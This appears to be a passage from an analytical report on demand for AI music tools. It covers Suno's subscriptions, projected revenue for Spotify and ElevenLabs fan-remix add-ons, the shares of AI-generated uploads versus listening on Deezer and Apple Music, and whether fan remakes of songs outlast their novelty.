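Suno has shown that people will pay to make music with AI. Axios reports that more than 100 million people have used it, that it has more than 2 million paying subscribers, and that its annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February 2026. That is about $150 per subscriber a year, or $12.50 a month.

About 2% of the 100 million people who have ever tried Suno are subscribers. The share of current users who pay must be higher, since many people will have made one song and left. Suno also sells a different product from a fan platform. Its customers can make original songs, download some of them and, on paid plans, use them commercially. Udio's subscribers were furious when they lost downloads, so at least some people pay because they can take the music elsewhere.

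Spotify's paid add-on will be a better guide to demand. If 1% of Spotify's 290 million subscribers bought it at $4.50 a month, those 2.9 million buyers would pay about $157 million a year, to be divided among Spotify, labels, publishers and artists. Universal's revenue in a single quarter is more than 20 times that total.

If 100,000 people paid the same price for ElevenLabs' platform, the company would earn $5.4 million a year, around 1% of its recurring revenue in May 2026. ElevenLabs could charge more than Spotify, but people who already pay for streaming will compare the two prices.

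None of the surveys described here asked people what they would pay to remake songs by artists they like. Even if one had, readers would need to discount the answers somewhat, because people can tell a pollster they would subscribe without having to pay.

### How much AI music is uploaded and how much is played

AI tracks make up a large share of new uploads but a very small share of listening. The table shows figures for fully AI-generated music on Deezer and Apple Music. Its rows come, in order, from RouteNote, a music distributor; Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026); Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026); and AppleInsider.

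| Service and date | Share of new uploads | Share of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer, 2025 | about 30% | 0.5% |
| Deezer, April 2026 | about 44% | less than 3% |
| Deezer, June 2026 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |
| Apple Music, April 2026 | more than a third | less than 0.5% |

Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters typically upload tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. If the 85% figure still held in June 2026, genuine plays of AI tracks would be 0.15–0.45% of all streams, close to Apple's figure.

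Estimates of AI music uploads differ partly because they count different things. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) covers a study of music released in July 2026. Kielty's *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (2026) explains that the 40% includes AI-assisted tracks, although its headline mentions only AI-generated music. A song with a human singer and AI drums could count in the study but not in Deezer's figures. Uploaders had labelled about a third of the study's AI tracks as human-made, so a count based on their declarations would be too low.

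Lubnina gives estimates ranging from 5% to 40% of new uploads in Russia, and BFM.ru mentions figures of up to 50% on both Russian and foreign services. Comparing these figures requires knowing which tracks they include and how the services detected them.

The gap between AI tracks' share of uploads and their share of listening partly reflects how the two shares are measured, so it is weaker evidence of listeners' dislike than it may seem. The upload share covers only new tracks, while the listening share covers everything on the service, including decades of hits. New songs by unknown human musicians get very few plays too. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with human tracks by equally obscure acts from the same month. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so listeners there have fewer chances to come across them.

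More AI listening may happen elsewhere. In a Morgan Stanley survey described by RouteNote, 60% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said they listened to AI music, for an average of three hours a week, and YouTube and TikTok were the most popular places to hear it. Respondents estimated their own listening, and some may have counted joke songs in videos or missed AI music they didn't recognise. According to The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025), the AI band the Velvet Sundown reached a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its origins became public.

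Many listeners probably have fully AI-generated music in their playlists without knowing it. In the Ipsos survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained none. But Deezer found at least one such track in the playlists of nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to it from other services in October 2026. The comparison is rough, because the two groups aren't the same people and a single track in a library of thousands was enough to count.

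Fan-made versions should find listeners more easily than the average AI upload, because they start with a song and a singer that people already like. But listeners can always easily play the original instead, and it is usually better. Play counts on Udio's current site are low, which is discouraging, though its users mostly make new songs rather than remakes of hits.

### Deeper attachment or a passing novelty

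Record companies hope that fans who remake a song will grow closer to its artist. Kyncl wrote that the new platforms will let people "remix and interact with music they know and love", and he expects income from this to grow. In *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, Angelo (2026) sees the licensing deals partly as a bet that letting fans play with the technology may demystify it.

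Demand for remaking songs is most plausible among a small group of devoted fans. RouteNote doubts that average listeners want AI tools for making music inspired by their favourite acts, but points to Luminate's more hopeful view of apps like Weverse, where fans, many of them of K-pop, gather around particular artists. These fans already make videos, artwork and fiction about those artists. A platform that sold to them could do well with a modest number of users if the artists they care about took part.

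Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, compares AI music with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which could produce almost unlimited astonishing clips that few people wanted to watch. He says music is even harder for AI because fans fall in love with artists and not just songs. This is a strong argument against anonymous AI acts but a weaker one against a service whose main attraction is the artist. Still, a fan might love Vale precisely because of how she sings "Salt Road" and see no point in changing it.

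The Sora comparison is more useful as a warning that novelty fades. Turning a ballad into heavy metal is funny at first, and perhaps still is the fifth time, but a subscription service needs interest that lasts longer. Elf.Tech was used 15,000 times, but we can't tell from that total how many people came back. For any of the new services, the figure to watch is how many subscribers are still making versions after six months, which will be almost impossible to judge from launch-week totals.

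Even a popular tool might draw listeners away from the original recordings, with the effects on streaming royalties described earlier. Altered versions of "Bloody Mary" and "Sure Thing" sent people back to the old recordings, which suggests the opposite can also happen. But these are famous successes chosen in hindsight, and a vast number of other altered songs did not revive interest in the originals.

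During the research preview it has promised, Spotify could test whether access to the tool changes how often people play the original songs. It could give the tool to a random selection of the subscribers who asked for it, make the rest wait, and compare the two groups' plays of the originals over the following months. ElevenLabs couldn't run the same test alone, because its users will do most of their ordinary listening on other companies' services.
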